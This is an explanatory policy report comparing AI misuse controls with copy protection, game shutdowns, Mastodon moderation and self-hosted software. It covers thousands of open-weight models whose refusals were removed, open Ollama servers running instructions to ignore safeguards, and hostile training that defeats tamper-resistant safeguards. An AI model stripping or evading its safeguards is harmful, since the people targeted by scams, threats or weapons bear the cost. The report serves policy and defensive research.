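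A harmful prompt is more like that willing exchange. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports of people who tried to generate abuse images by uploading pictures and typing instructions, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Those requests had no recipient who could complain, so the survey's encouraging result for user reports doesn't apply to AI. Its result for abuse images is the better guide.

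The model receives the prompt and can refuse it, which a messaging app cannot do. But a refusal doesn't alert anyone unless the service has a way to pass on a warning. Other people may report the harm later, when a scam message reaches its target or a fake video spreads. By then the damage may have begun, and they usually won't know which AI system helped make the message or video. In the Florida case, the woman the man threatened to kill was not part of his conversation with ChatGPT, so she could not have reported it.

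## What does copy protection show about controls that buyers dislike?

Copy protection, also called digital rights management or DRM, limits what a buyer can do with a song, book, film or game. Unlike encrypted messaging, it has more to do with independence than with privacy, since the seller still decides how customers may use what they have paid for. Record labels gave up protection on downloads and sold more music. Game publishers still pay for it because it raises their revenue in the weeks after a release. Streaming services control music more tightly than the labels ever did, and few customers complain. Sellers mostly kept the controls that earned them money, so they may not keep AI safety controls, which mostly benefit people who aren't customers.

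### A lock on the buyer's own device

A seller who uses copy protection encrypts the file and gives the key only to approved software, which unlocks the file under the seller's conditions. For example, someone who bought a song from Apple's iTunes store in 2003 could play it on any iPod in the household but had more trouble moving it between computers (Zhang, 2014, *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*).

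This method is weak because the buyer's device must hold both the locked file and its key. A buyer with enough skill can extract the key, or capture the music after the software unlocks it. An AI provider's filters don't have this weakness because they run on servers that users can't take apart.

If one buyer breaks the copy protection, that person can put an unprotected copy online for everyone else to download. Security engineers call this "break once, run everywhere." In 1999 a small program called DeCSS removed the protection from DVDs, and people who knew nothing about encryption could use it or watch films that others had copied with it. The US had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act the year before, with criminal penalties for supplying tools of this kind, but punishing suppliers couldn't recall the copies already made.

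Once someone breaks a song's copy protection, it restricts only the people who paid. A pirated song plays on any device and keeps working if the store closes, while a song from Microsoft's Zune store would not play on other companies' players. Zhang points out that some customers may pirate music just to avoid such trouble. Copy protection can also damage the customer's property. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold millions of CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on Windows computers. The software hid itself in a way that other people's malware could also use, and the company had to recall the discs.

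### Why the record labels gave up

In 2006, copy protection covered only a small share of the music sold. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that online stores sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs that year, while the labels sold more than 20 billion songs on CDs, nearly all without protection. Anyone who wanted to pirate an album could copy the CD.

In April 2007, EMI became the first of the four major labels to drop copy protection from its whole catalog. Barney Wragg, who ran EMI's digital operations, told Zhang that protection made music cumbersome to use and had never stopped determined pirates. The rest of the industry was so annoyed that he was, in his word, "ostracized." Sony, Universal and Warner began selling part of their catalogs without protection on Amazon in autumn 2007. They dropped protection completely in April 2009, after reaching a deal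 with Apple, which controlled more than 80% of online music sales.

For two years, EMI's downloads had no protection while most of the other labels' still did. Zhang used this difference to estimate how protection had affected sales. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other labels' sales after April 2007 from the change in EMI's sales over the same months. Anything that affected all four labels equally, such as a recession or the growth of iTunes, cancels out. The sample covered monthly US sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists, chosen to include obscure records as well as hits. All the albums had come out before 2007, so no label could have released them in response to EMI's decision.

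Removing copy protection from albums raised their digital sales by about 10%. Zhang's estimates ranged from 8% to 13%, depending on which albums and other influences Zhang included. Hits gained nothing, but sales of lower-selling albums rose by 30% in the 2014 working paper and 40% in the final version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*.

Zhang's explanation is that people discover unfamiliar music when friends share it, whereas they have already heard the hits on the radio. Zhang tested this with artists such as Al Green, who had albums on both EMI and another major label. If listeners had just valued unprotected files more, only Green's EMI albums should have sold more. If they were discovering the artist, his albums on the other label should have sold more too, even though those were still protected. For such artists, the lower-selling albums on other labels did sell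 more.

When Apple began selling EMI's songs without copy protection, it also gave them better sound quality and at first charged $1.29 instead of 99 cents. The sound or the price could explain some of the change in EMI's own sales, but neither would explain why an artist's albums on another label sold more.

The 10% is an average that gives an obscure album the same weight as a hit, so revenue didn't necessarily rise by 10%. In Zhang's sample, albums that sold fewer than 50,000 copies in their first three years made up almost half of the titles but only 2% of total sales. If those albums alone had gained 40%, a label's total sales would have risen by less than 1%. Wragg recalled that EMI's digital sales rose by about 10% overall, but his figure has no comparison group, and digital sales were growing anyway.

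The study is good evidence that the labels lost little by removing copy protection. It is weaker evidence of how much customers disliked the protection, because most of the benefit of removing it seems to have come from listeners who found new music. The study also doesn't show that protection is useless where pirates have no easier source of copies.

### A lock that has to last only a few weeks

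New PC games are a better test, because most have no equivalent of the unprotected CD. Many publishers add Denuvo, a program that builds checks into a game's code so that pirates have to find and disable them. Many players dislike it, partly because they blame it for slowing games down. Pirates eventually defeat it in many games, but how long this takes varies greatly.

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, used that variation in a 2024 study of 86 games released with Denuvo on Steam, the largest PC game store, between 2014 and 2022. He compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games that pirates had not yet cracked. The comparison would mislead if pirates cracked the best or most expensive games first, but he found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked sooner.

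A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After twelve weeks the loss was close to zero, because most people who were going to buy the game had already done so. Copy protection that holds for six weeks therefore gives the publisher about three-quarters of the benefit of protection that never fails.

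Volckmann had no access to publishers' accounts, so he estimated sales from user reviews and player counts on Steam. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the decline over time makes sense for a product that sells mainly at launch.

Volckmann's result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang's, because the two studies measured different things. EMI removed protection for everyone, so its sales reflected both the losses to piracy and the gains from easier sharing. When pirates crack Denuvo, paying customers still have it on their computers, so Volckmann's figure includes the losses to piracy but no gain from happier buyers. It also leaves out people who refused to buy a protected game, because every game in the sample had protection.

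According to heise's *Games*, Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks with very little loss, and might win over some buyers who strongly dislike it. Some publishers already remove it after a while, which would give them most of the protection's value and spare later customers the nuisance.

A breakable control can therefore be worth having if most of its value comes early. In AI, the nearest equivalent of the twelve weeks is the capability gap, or how long the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. A game becomes less worth pirating as its sales fade, but instructions for making a weapon are no less dangerous a year later. A delay reduces that kind of harm only if someone uses the time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them.

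### Strong control with little revolt

Streaming gave the music industry more control than protected downloads had. Songs that a Spotify subscriber saves to a phone for offline listening are encrypted, play only in Spotify's app and stop working when the subscription ends. A customer who bought a protected song in 2003 kept it without paying again. Yet by 2024 streaming brought in more than four-fifths of US recorded-music revenue, and downloads had almost disappeared.

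Customers accepted this because they got so much in return. For roughly the price of one album a month, or for free with advertisements, they could play tens of millions of songs on nearly any device. The lock also rarely got in their way. People playing a song don't notice that the file is encrypted, as they would if the encryption stopped them from moving their music collection to a new computer.

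Many players objected in 2004 when Valve required them to install its Steam software to play Half-Life 2, even if they had bought the game on a disc. Valve later added automatic updates, frequent discounts and saved games that players could load on other computers. Its co-founder, Gabe Newell, argued that piracy was usually a problem of service rather than price. Players can buy games without copy protection from GOG, but that store has stayed much smaller than Steam. GOG's size may understate the demand for unprotected games, because many publishers won't sell their newest ones there.

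Buyers do sometimes revolt against controls they dislike. In June 2013 Microsoft announced that its new Xbox One console would have to connect to the internet at least once every 24 hours, and that publishers could restrict the resale of games on disc. Players were furious. Sony promised that its rival PlayStation 4 would have neither restriction, and Microsoft dropped both within two weeks. The Xbox rules would have taken away something players were used to in exchange for benefits most didn't want, and a comparable console without those rules was about to go on sale.

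Hosted chatbots are more like Spotify than the Xbox, because their users have never had a copy of the model to lose and the best models come only with the provider's controls. Most people never notice misuse monitoring but do notice when a model refuses a harmless request, so refusals will probably drive away more customers than monitoring will, at least among those who don't handle other people's secrets. As open-weight models improve, dissatisfied customers will also have an alternative, just as Xbox customers had the PlayStation.

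### When the seller takes the product back

Customers who put up with restrictions on use may still object when a seller withdraws the product. In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles. The company offering those editions in Amazon's store had no right to sell them in the United States. Amazon refunded the price, but many owners hadn't known that it could remotely remove books from their devices. One high-school student sued after he lost the use of notes he had made for a class.

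Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, apologized and called the deletion "stupid." In a settlement, Amazon promised not to delete books from American customers' Kindles again, except in some cases, such as when a customer asked for a refund or a court or regulator ordered it. Amazon kept the technical ability to delete books but agreed to limit its use. That seems to have been enough for most customers, because the Kindle remained the leading e-reader in the United States. A similar promise from an AI provider would reassure people who fear a careless business decision, but not those who worry about governments, because an exception for official orders would cover a case like the suspension of Fable 5.

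Online games brought the issue back on a larger scale. The Crew, a racing game that the French publisher Ubisoft released in 2014, needed a connection to Ubisoft's servers even when a person played alone. Rodriguez-Amat (2026) reports in *Stop Killing Videogames* that everyone who had bought the game lost access when it was shut down in April 2024. The French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir has taken the matter to court.

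Ross Scott, an American who makes videos about games, responded by starting the Stop Killing Games campaign. It petitioned the European Union for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when they end support. A publisher could, for example, release a version that works offline or let players run their own servers. The campaign didn't ask publishers to keep paying for servers or to give up their copyright, and the organizers said the petition was meant only for future games.

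The European Commission (2026) counted more than 1.29 million valid signatures on the petition, which needed one million. The petition also had to reach a threshold in at least seven EU countries, and it did so in 24 of the 27. Three in four Europeans play video games, so roughly 0.4% of players signed. Many others may agree with the petition, but the signatures show active support from only a small, committed minority.

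On June 16, 2026, the European Commission refused to propose the law. It concluded in *On the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026) that a duty to keep games playable would not be proportionate, because publishers have intellectual property rights and are generally free to end a service, and because the duty could be expensive for an industry that was already laying people off. The Commission offered instead to explore a voluntary code of conduct with the industry.

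The Commission also pointed to rights that buyers already have. If a customer pays in advance for five years and the company ends the service after four, the customer can claim a refund for the fifth. If the contract sets no end date, the refund depends on how long the customer could reasonably have expected the game to last. But consumer groups told the Commission that players mainly want to keep their games rather than get money back. People attached to an old AI model would probably feel the same way about a subscription refund.

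The industry's trade associations argued, among other things, that games could become dangerous for players once companies stopped maintaining them, and the Commission accepted that private servers might have poor moderation or weak security. Companies with a commercial reason to keep control benefit from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. It is weakest for single-player games that go online only to check that the player has paid. Consumer groups said these could easily keep working without the publisher.

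An AI company could make the same argument against releasing the weights of a retired model, and its case would be stronger because a released model might help someone harm people who never used it, while a badly run game server mostly harms the people who choose to play on it. The developer also could not take the model back after releasing it.

Governments elsewhere have been just as reluctant to act. The British government said in 2025 that it had no plans to change the law on disabled games. California already requires sellers to tell customers when a digital purchase is only a license. A stronger bill there would have required publishers to offer a way to keep playing, such as an offline mode, unless security or legal reasons made this impossible. It passed the State Assembly 43 to 16 in May 2026 but failed in a Senate committee on June 29, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026).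 The committee voted 4 to 3 in favor, but four members didn't vote, so the bill fell short of the majority it needed.

After the refusal, the campaign turned to amending the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act (Techdirt, *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU*, 2026). A draft of that law leaked in November, and two trade bodies called its proposed limits on loot boxes (randomized purchases inside games), virtual currencies and similar features "game over" for the European industry (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026). In the United States, Representative Ritchie Torres announced a bill in October that would also cover online games that companies shut down (Wilde, *US lawmaker calls videogame purchases rentals disguised as sales*, 2026). The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write rules under which buying a game means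 owning it (TechSpot, *New proposed bill would make video games something you own, not rent*, 2026).

Stop Killing Games campaigns for a narrow form of independence. Under its petition, publishers could still monitor players and ban cheats for as long as they run a game, but would have to leave something usable afterward. Many businesses that depend on an AI model would likewise accept less than full independence, such as long notice and an easy way to move.

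### How far the comparison holds for AI

Sellers fought for copy protection because it protected their own income. They paid for the technology, lobbied for laws and sued people who broke it. EMI stopped using copy protection when it decided the restrictions were driving customers away, and the other labels followed within two years. Publishers still use it where it is profitable, as with new PC games, despite complaints.

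Misuse controls mostly protect people other than the customer. The woman in the Florida case was in danger from a ChatGPT user, and her safety earned OpenAI nothing. A provider that loosens its filters wins back customers who are tired of refusals, while other people bear much of the harm. If AI companies behave like record labels, they will give up these controls more readily than the labels gave up copy protection. Lawsuits such as British Columbia's shift some of the cost of the harm back to the provider, which gives it more reason to keep the controls.

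The technical comparison is more encouraging, because a closed, hosted AI model never leaves the provider's servers and its users have only the answers it gave them. A song has to reach the customer's device before anyone can listen to it. Even a game like The Crew puts much of the product on the buyer's machine, so fans can sometimes revive a discontinued game by working out what its server did and building a replacement.

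| Product | What the customer holds | What others gain if one person breaks the control | What remains after the seller withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected download | The whole file and a hidden key | An unlocked copy for everyone | The file, until it needs the seller's approval again |
| Streamed music | At most a temporary locked copy | A recording | Nothing |
| Game that needs a server | Much of the game | A cracked copy that still lacks the server | Whatever fans can rebuild |
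| Hosted closed AI model | Only the answers | A trick that works until the provider blocks it | Saved answers |
| Open-weight AI model | The whole model | An altered model for everyone | The whole model |

Hosting also gives providers a commercial reason to keep two of their three controls, revocation and remote shutdown. A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights private so that competitors can't run it for free, and it needs to be able to cut off customers who don't pay. It therefore has both controls whether or not it cares about safety. Similarly, Spotify can close an account because it has to collect subscriptions.

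Misuse monitoring has weaker commercial support. Catching stolen credit cards and fake accounts saves the provider money, but looking for weapons research or threats of violence takes staff and computing power and brings in no revenue. Monitoring can also put off good customers, as Anthropic found when businesses objected to its 30-day retention rule. If market pressure removes any of the three controls, monitoring will probably go first.

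A partial failure also matters more for some kinds of AI misuse than for copy protection. A publisher that loses 5% of a game's revenue to piracy can still make a profit. Stopping 95% of attempted scams does a lot of good, because each scam prevented spares someone a loss. But if a provider stops 95% of serious attempts to make a biological weapon, the remaining few could still cause a catastrophe.

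## Do safety features survive in software and models that people run themselves?

Safety features usually survive in self-hosted software if they come switched on and need no upkeep, but they often lapse if someone has to install, update or check them. The refusals trained into an open-weight model need no upkeep, so most downloaded copies probably still have them. But a single person can remove a model's refusals and share the result. People have uploaded thousands of altered models since 2024, and anyone who wants to misuse AI can download one.

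### Updates and abandoned servers

A company that runs its own software can fix a flaw once and protect every user. When people host the software themselves, each owner has to install the fix unless the program does so automatically. WordPress, free software that runs a large share of the world's websites, has installed minor security fixes automatically since 2013. In January 2017 its developers released a fix for a serious flaw and kept the flaw secret for about a week so that most sites could update before attackers learned of it. Attackers then defaced more than a million pages on sites that still had the old version.

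Owners who update software by hand are often slow to do so. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes scans by Censys, a company that maps machines reachable over the internet. Owners of exposed servers running Jenkins, a tool for building software, upgraded 5% to 9% of them a month and hardly sped up when a new flaw became public. At that pace, more than half of the servers would still have the same version after six months. Censys also tracked four business products for more than two years. The share of servers on the oldest versions barely changed, probably because their owners had abandoned those servers.

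Owners update their software faster when they are in danger themselves. In a typical month, they upgraded only 1.9% of servers running Cleo, a file-transfer program, until a ransomware gang claimed to have attacked Cleo users. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers that Censys saw again had a newer version. Weak safeguards in an AI model don't create the same urgency, because a model that helps someone write malware mostly harms other people, while an outdated Cleo server exposes its owner's files.

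Automatic updates leave some power with the developer, because a company that can send security fixes to its customers' computers can also send changes they don't want. A customer who wants full independence may switch updates off and lose the fixes too. The update system itself can also be insecure. In *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, NewMaxx (2026) advised Windows users of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, to turn off automatic updates because the updater had unfixed flaws.

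A downloaded model gets no automatic fixes. A prompt that defeats its refusals will keep working on every saved copy, even after the developer releases a better model.

### AI servers open to anyone

Ollama's normal installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. It doesn't ask for a password, so if the owner opens it to the internet, anyone who finds it can use, delete or add models. Some owners do this on purpose, to reach their model from another device. Others may do it by accident. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard instructions for installing Ollama through Docker, a common way of packaging software for servers, make it accept outside connections.

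Xu and colleagues scanned the internet every day for a year and found 10,473 open Ollama servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last. The most recent scan, by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026, found 7,675. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that 55% of these had signs of outside access, such as models loaded from an unfamiliar address. Some of the signs dated from June, so those servers' owners had apparently gone five months without checking which models were on their machines.

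Other scans found many more open Ollama servers. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) counted 32,723 on one day in July. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and Censys, recorded 175,108 over 293 days.

| Scan | Period | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 in total |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 in total |
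| Xu and colleagues | February 13, 2026 | 16,059 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | July 4, 2026 | 32,723 |
| Rapid7 | November 10, 2026 | 7,675 |

The totals are much higher because they count every internet address where a server appeared even once. Half of the addresses in the year-long study appeared on five days or fewer, and a server that changed its address was counted twice. The one-day figures come from teams with different scanning methods, so the drop between July and November doesn't show that owners have become more careful.

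These scans can't show what proportion of Ollama users leave their servers open, because they can't detect installations that keep the safe default, and nobody knows how many of those exist. The default could be protecting millions of people even though tens of thousands bypass it.

The year of daily scans also shows that owners rarely installed security fixes. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues identified the addresses with an outdated version and checked them again on the last day. By then, at most 2.9% had a fixed version, between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and the rest were still out of date. The most common version over the year was a 2024 release with a flaw that could let an outsider take over the machine.

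The true rate of updating was probably higher than 2.9%, because some owners will have replaced an old server with a new one at another address, which would appear in the data as one server disappearing and another appearing. But hundreds of new addresses appeared with versions that were already out of date. The share of vulnerable servers fell for most of the flaws, mainly because new servers tended to have newer software.

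An open server gives strangers AI that no provider monitors. They can use it without an account and without paying, while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS warned that criminals could use these servers to write spam and phishing messages. It also found that nearly half of the servers offered models that can operate other software. Neither SentinelLABS nor Rapid7 measured how much harmful work strangers actually ran on them.

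Many of these servers are also less independent than they look. Cornelißen noted that 79% listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. Anyone who uses such a model relies on a provider, even though the program is on their own machine. If the owner has signed in, a stranger may also be able to use the owner's account. Rapid7 couldn't tell how many owners had signed in, and intruders may have added some of the listed models.

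### Prompts that stay on the computer

Running a model locally keeps prompts away from AI companies. Ibrahim and colleagues monitored the network during 205 Ollama sessions and saw no attempt to send anything out. In a similar test of LM Studio, they saw no prompts leave the computer. But the prompts remained readable on the computer itself.

The researchers tested llama.cpp, the engine inside many local AI programs, by putting a random code in each prompt and then searching the computer's memory for it. After each answer, between 13 and 14 readable copies of the prompt were still in memory. When 12 people used the same server one after another, the researchers could recover prompts from 11 of them. The software copies each prompt several times while preparing it for the model, then releases the memory without erasing it.

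A patch that erased some of the copies of prompts in the server program's memory removed 69% of the recoverable text and slowed the model by less than 1%. The researchers could still recover prompts from the same number of people, because at least one copy of each survived. After they shut down the server program, they found no copies in the memory they could examine.

For one person on a home computer, this is a modest risk. An attacker would need a program running under that person's account, and such a program could often read their documents anyway. The risk is greater when several people share a server, as in a small law firm that wants to keep its clients' secrets from OpenAI. When the server's owner had turned on a feature that saves conversations, one user could load another user's saved conversation in all 200 trials. In 126 of them, the model then repeated the other person's secret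 code.

LM Studio also wrote prompts to a log file on disk by default, and the researchers could read them days later. Changing one setting stopped the logging. The researchers found no such copies in the Ollama files they checked. Investigators who seize a laptop, as the FBI seized Heppner's devices, could read a log like LM Studio's.

Leftover data on an open server can reach strangers. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let an outsider read the server's memory with three requests. NewMaxx warned that the leaked data could include passwords to other services and other users' conversations. Ollama had released a fix in February, but each owner still had to install it. People who leave ChatGPT for a badly maintained server of their own may therefore end up with less privacy than before.

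### Rules that each server sets for itself

On self-hosted social networks, moderation by server owners can take the place of central control. Mastodon is free software for running a Twitter-like social network. Nobody owns the whole network. Thousands of people and groups run their own servers, and users can follow and message people on other servers. Each server's owner writes its rules and decides whom to ban. Owners can also block an entire server so that its posts no longer reach their users.

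In July 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, tested this system by rebuilding its site on Mastodon's code. In 2018 a man had posted on Gab just before killing 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Gab's web host and payment companies then dropped it, and Apple and Google were already keeping its app out of their stores. Using Mastodon's code would let Gab's members log in through apps made for Mastodon. Mastodon's developers objected, but their license allows anyone to use the software.

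Many Mastodon servers blocked Gab, and the makers of several apps stopped their apps from connecting to it. Gab later ended its connection to the other servers. The blocks kept Gab's posts away from most Mastodon users, and no central authority had to order them. Gab stayed open, and its members could still post to one another.

Gab also had to keep its own version of the software secure. In 2021 intruders stole about 70 gigabytes of its data, including private posts and messages, through a flaw that Gab's staff had introduced into its copy of the Mastodon code. People who modify software to escape someone else's rules also become responsible for protecting its users.

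Safety work that needs special tools is harder to spread across thousands of volunteers. In *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), Thiel and DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked about 325,000 posts from large Mastodon servers over two days and found 112 matches with known child sexual abuse images. Mastodon had no built-in check against lists of known images, so each server's owner would have had to arrange one.

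Mastodon's developers have some influence over server owners because they control the official website, where newcomers find servers. They list only servers whose owners promise to moderate hate speech and to give users three months' notice before closing. An owner who refuses can still use the software but won't get new members from the site.

Blocking works on Mastodon because a social network is worth little to people who can't reach anyone on it. Someone who runs an AI model at home only to get answers doesn't need other people's servers, so others have no connection to cut. Similar pressure could affect people who share a model with others or use it to act on websites.

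### Thousands of models without refusals

An open-weight model is often called uncensored when someone has removed its refusals. The most detailed count of these models is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), which covers uploads to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and looked through all uploads from 15 known producers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as false matches.

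The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies for ordinary computers, 547 blends of several models and 178 collections of training data. On average, people made 2.4 compressed copies of each original. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the other originals averaged about two.

A few people do much of the work of making altered models easy to use. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them made 36%. By contrast, 61% of the people who removed refusals had published only one model. On one of the three accounts, only 6% of the models were uncensored, because its owner converts almost anything people upload.

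10a Labs concluded that deleting an original model does little to make it less available, because copies survive on other accounts and sites. One of the three big copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies, after the researchers had collected their data. The report says copies remain elsewhere but doesn't count how many of the 936 are still available there, so it doesn't show how much the account's disappearance reduced access.

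Altering a model has also become easier. Before November 2025, producers published about 89 original altered models a month. After a tool that automates the work came out, they published about 338. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,000.

An altered model isn't necessarily dangerous. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the Hugging Face entries in the count. They are small enough to run on a laptop and much less capable than the leading models. Many of their users are probably tired of having harmless requests refused. Altered models also don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites another study by Sokhansanj, which examined 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74% of such requests.

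There is also commercial demand for uncensored models. Venice.ai, a hosted service that sells access to 144 models, paid a well-known producer to make an uncensored one, and other people have since made 73 copies of that model. Venice.ai sells uncensored access for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens. Its customers get fewer refusals, but only people who download a copy also get independence from the provider.

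To see what people build with these models, the researchers searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

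The malicious category is broad and includes tools for hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. A star is roughly a bookmark, so most of these projects probably attracted little attention, although a criminal's tool can do harm without being popular.

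Thirty percent of the applications used a single family of uncensored models, largely because developers can install it from Ollama's library with one command. New applications became more common in mid-2025, months before the tool that sped up the production of altered models. Developers seem to have been waiting for easier ways to run these models rather than for more of them.

The count has other weaknesses. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, so the error rate is unknown for both the count and the 25% figure. A keyword search misses models whose makers don't advertise what they have done. The study also left out private projects and Chinese sites such as ModelScope.

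### Why an earlier count was three times as high

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face in August 2025. A year later, 10a Labs counted 3,471. The second figure is lower because the two teams counted different things, not because the number of such models fell.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 11,598 | 3,471 |
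| Compressed copies and blends | Included | Counted separately |
| Models that never had safeguards | Included | Not included |
| How the team found them | Links to 1,218 models already known to be uncensored | Keywords and known producers |
| Check by hand | 84 models, all uncensored | None |

Lin and colleagues used software to infer that a model was probably uncensored if someone had made it from an uncensored model or trained it on harmful material. This method can find uncensored models whose descriptions give no sign of it. They found no mistakes in a sample of 84 models, which suggests an error rate below about 4% among the models they counted. They can't tell from this sample how many uncensored models they missed.

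Their count also includes base models, which developers release after the first stage of training, before teaching them to refuse. The most popular model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model, so it had no safeguards to remove.

The closest match to the earlier count of 11,598 is the later study's total for all altered models, which is 12,182 without the training data. Even these totals don't show that growth was slow, because the earlier count includes base models and could include models from before 2024, while the later one covers the months after the new tool appeared.

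### What share of downloads is altered?

Altered models are a small part of what Hugging Face offers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models there in 2025. The 12,182 altered models would be about 0.65% of that. Many of the 1.86 million do other jobs, such as sorting images, so the share among chatbots must be higher. But the site has grown since 2025, which would make the share lower.

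No published study gives total downloads for altered models alone, so their share of downloads is unknown. Popularity varies so much between models that 0.65% of models could account for a much larger or smaller share of downloads. Lin and colleagues found 25 uncensored models with over a million downloads each, but one of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had 19 million, and people who downloaded it weren't necessarily looking for a model without refusals.

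Ollama servers left open to the internet give a rough idea of what people run. In a year of daily scans, the ten most common models were all ordinary releases from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and they made up about a third of all the models recorded. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, whose standing instructions told the model to ignore its safeguards. The real number is higher, because the researchers could see those instructions on only some servers. Owners who leave a server open may differ from those who keep theirs private.

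These figures suggest that most people who run AI at home keep the original model, with its refusals intact. This protects somewhat against casual misuse, since the model will often refuse impulsive requests for something harmful. It does little to stop someone who plans to cause harm, because they can find an altered model in a few minutes.

### Safeguards meant to last

Some researchers are trying to make safeguards that survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile training, each of which slightly adjusts the model's weights. Qi and colleagues retested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test were enough to defeat the safeguards. A developer can test only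 some of the possible attacks, and after release an attacker has unlimited time to try others.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model that refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon may still contain the information, and someone who removes the refusal can get it. If the model was never trained on the material, an attacker has to add that training.

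*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a safeguard can survive further training. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without documents relevant to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. They also performed as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

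Those filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. Filtering therefore hinders people who depend on the model for expertise more than people who already have the right documents and want help understanding them.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reported a smaller effect. Filtering material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of those subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Performance on harmless subjects didn't suffer noticeably.

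OpenAI filtered some biological and chemical material from the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its high-risk level. In biology, it was slightly more capable than other open-weight models of the time. This kind of test is more informative than counting refusals because it measures what a model can do after someone removes its refusals. But the results apply only to those models, and a stronger model may be able to work out what its training data left out.

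Filtering training data is suited to preventing harms that depend on rare knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It can't prevent scams or harassment, because a model that can write an ordinary friendly message can also write a fraudulent one. Filtering is also difficult to apply to hacking, since defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.

A developer also has to filter the data before training, so the method can't be applied to models that people have already downloaded. Filtering is much more useful if every developer of a strong open-weight model does it, because users who want the missing knowledge, including attackers, could otherwise switch to an unfiltered model of similar ability.

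## Can a provider keep misuse under control without reading conversations?

A provider that cannot read conversations can still refuse plainly harmful requests, because its filters can run in the same locked part of the server as the model. But it will usually miss a user who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking chats, and it will have no transcript to give the police. Small companies such as Maple were already selling services whose conversations they cannot read when Meta announced one for WhatsApp on May 13, 2026. OpenAI began testing its own version with a few business customers in November.

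### From the phone to the sealed server and back

An encrypted messaging service can deliver messages without decrypting them, but a chatbot's model needs readable text. The strongest models are too large to run on a phone, so a sealed service decrypts the prompt on the provider's server, inside a trusted execution environment. Meta builds this environment for its Incognito Chat service from AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the computing. The hardware is meant to prevent the server's operating system and Meta's own administrators from reading the data inside.

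Meta published the basic steps in 2025, when it used the system only to summarize messages and suggest wording. Two privacy scholars, Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how it handles a conversation with Meta's chatbot:

1. The app obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp but doesn't identify the user.
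2. The app connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but not the question. Meta receives the scrambled question but not the address.
3. The server's hardware produces a signed record of the software in the trusted execution environment. The app compares it with a public log and sends nothing if the two differ.
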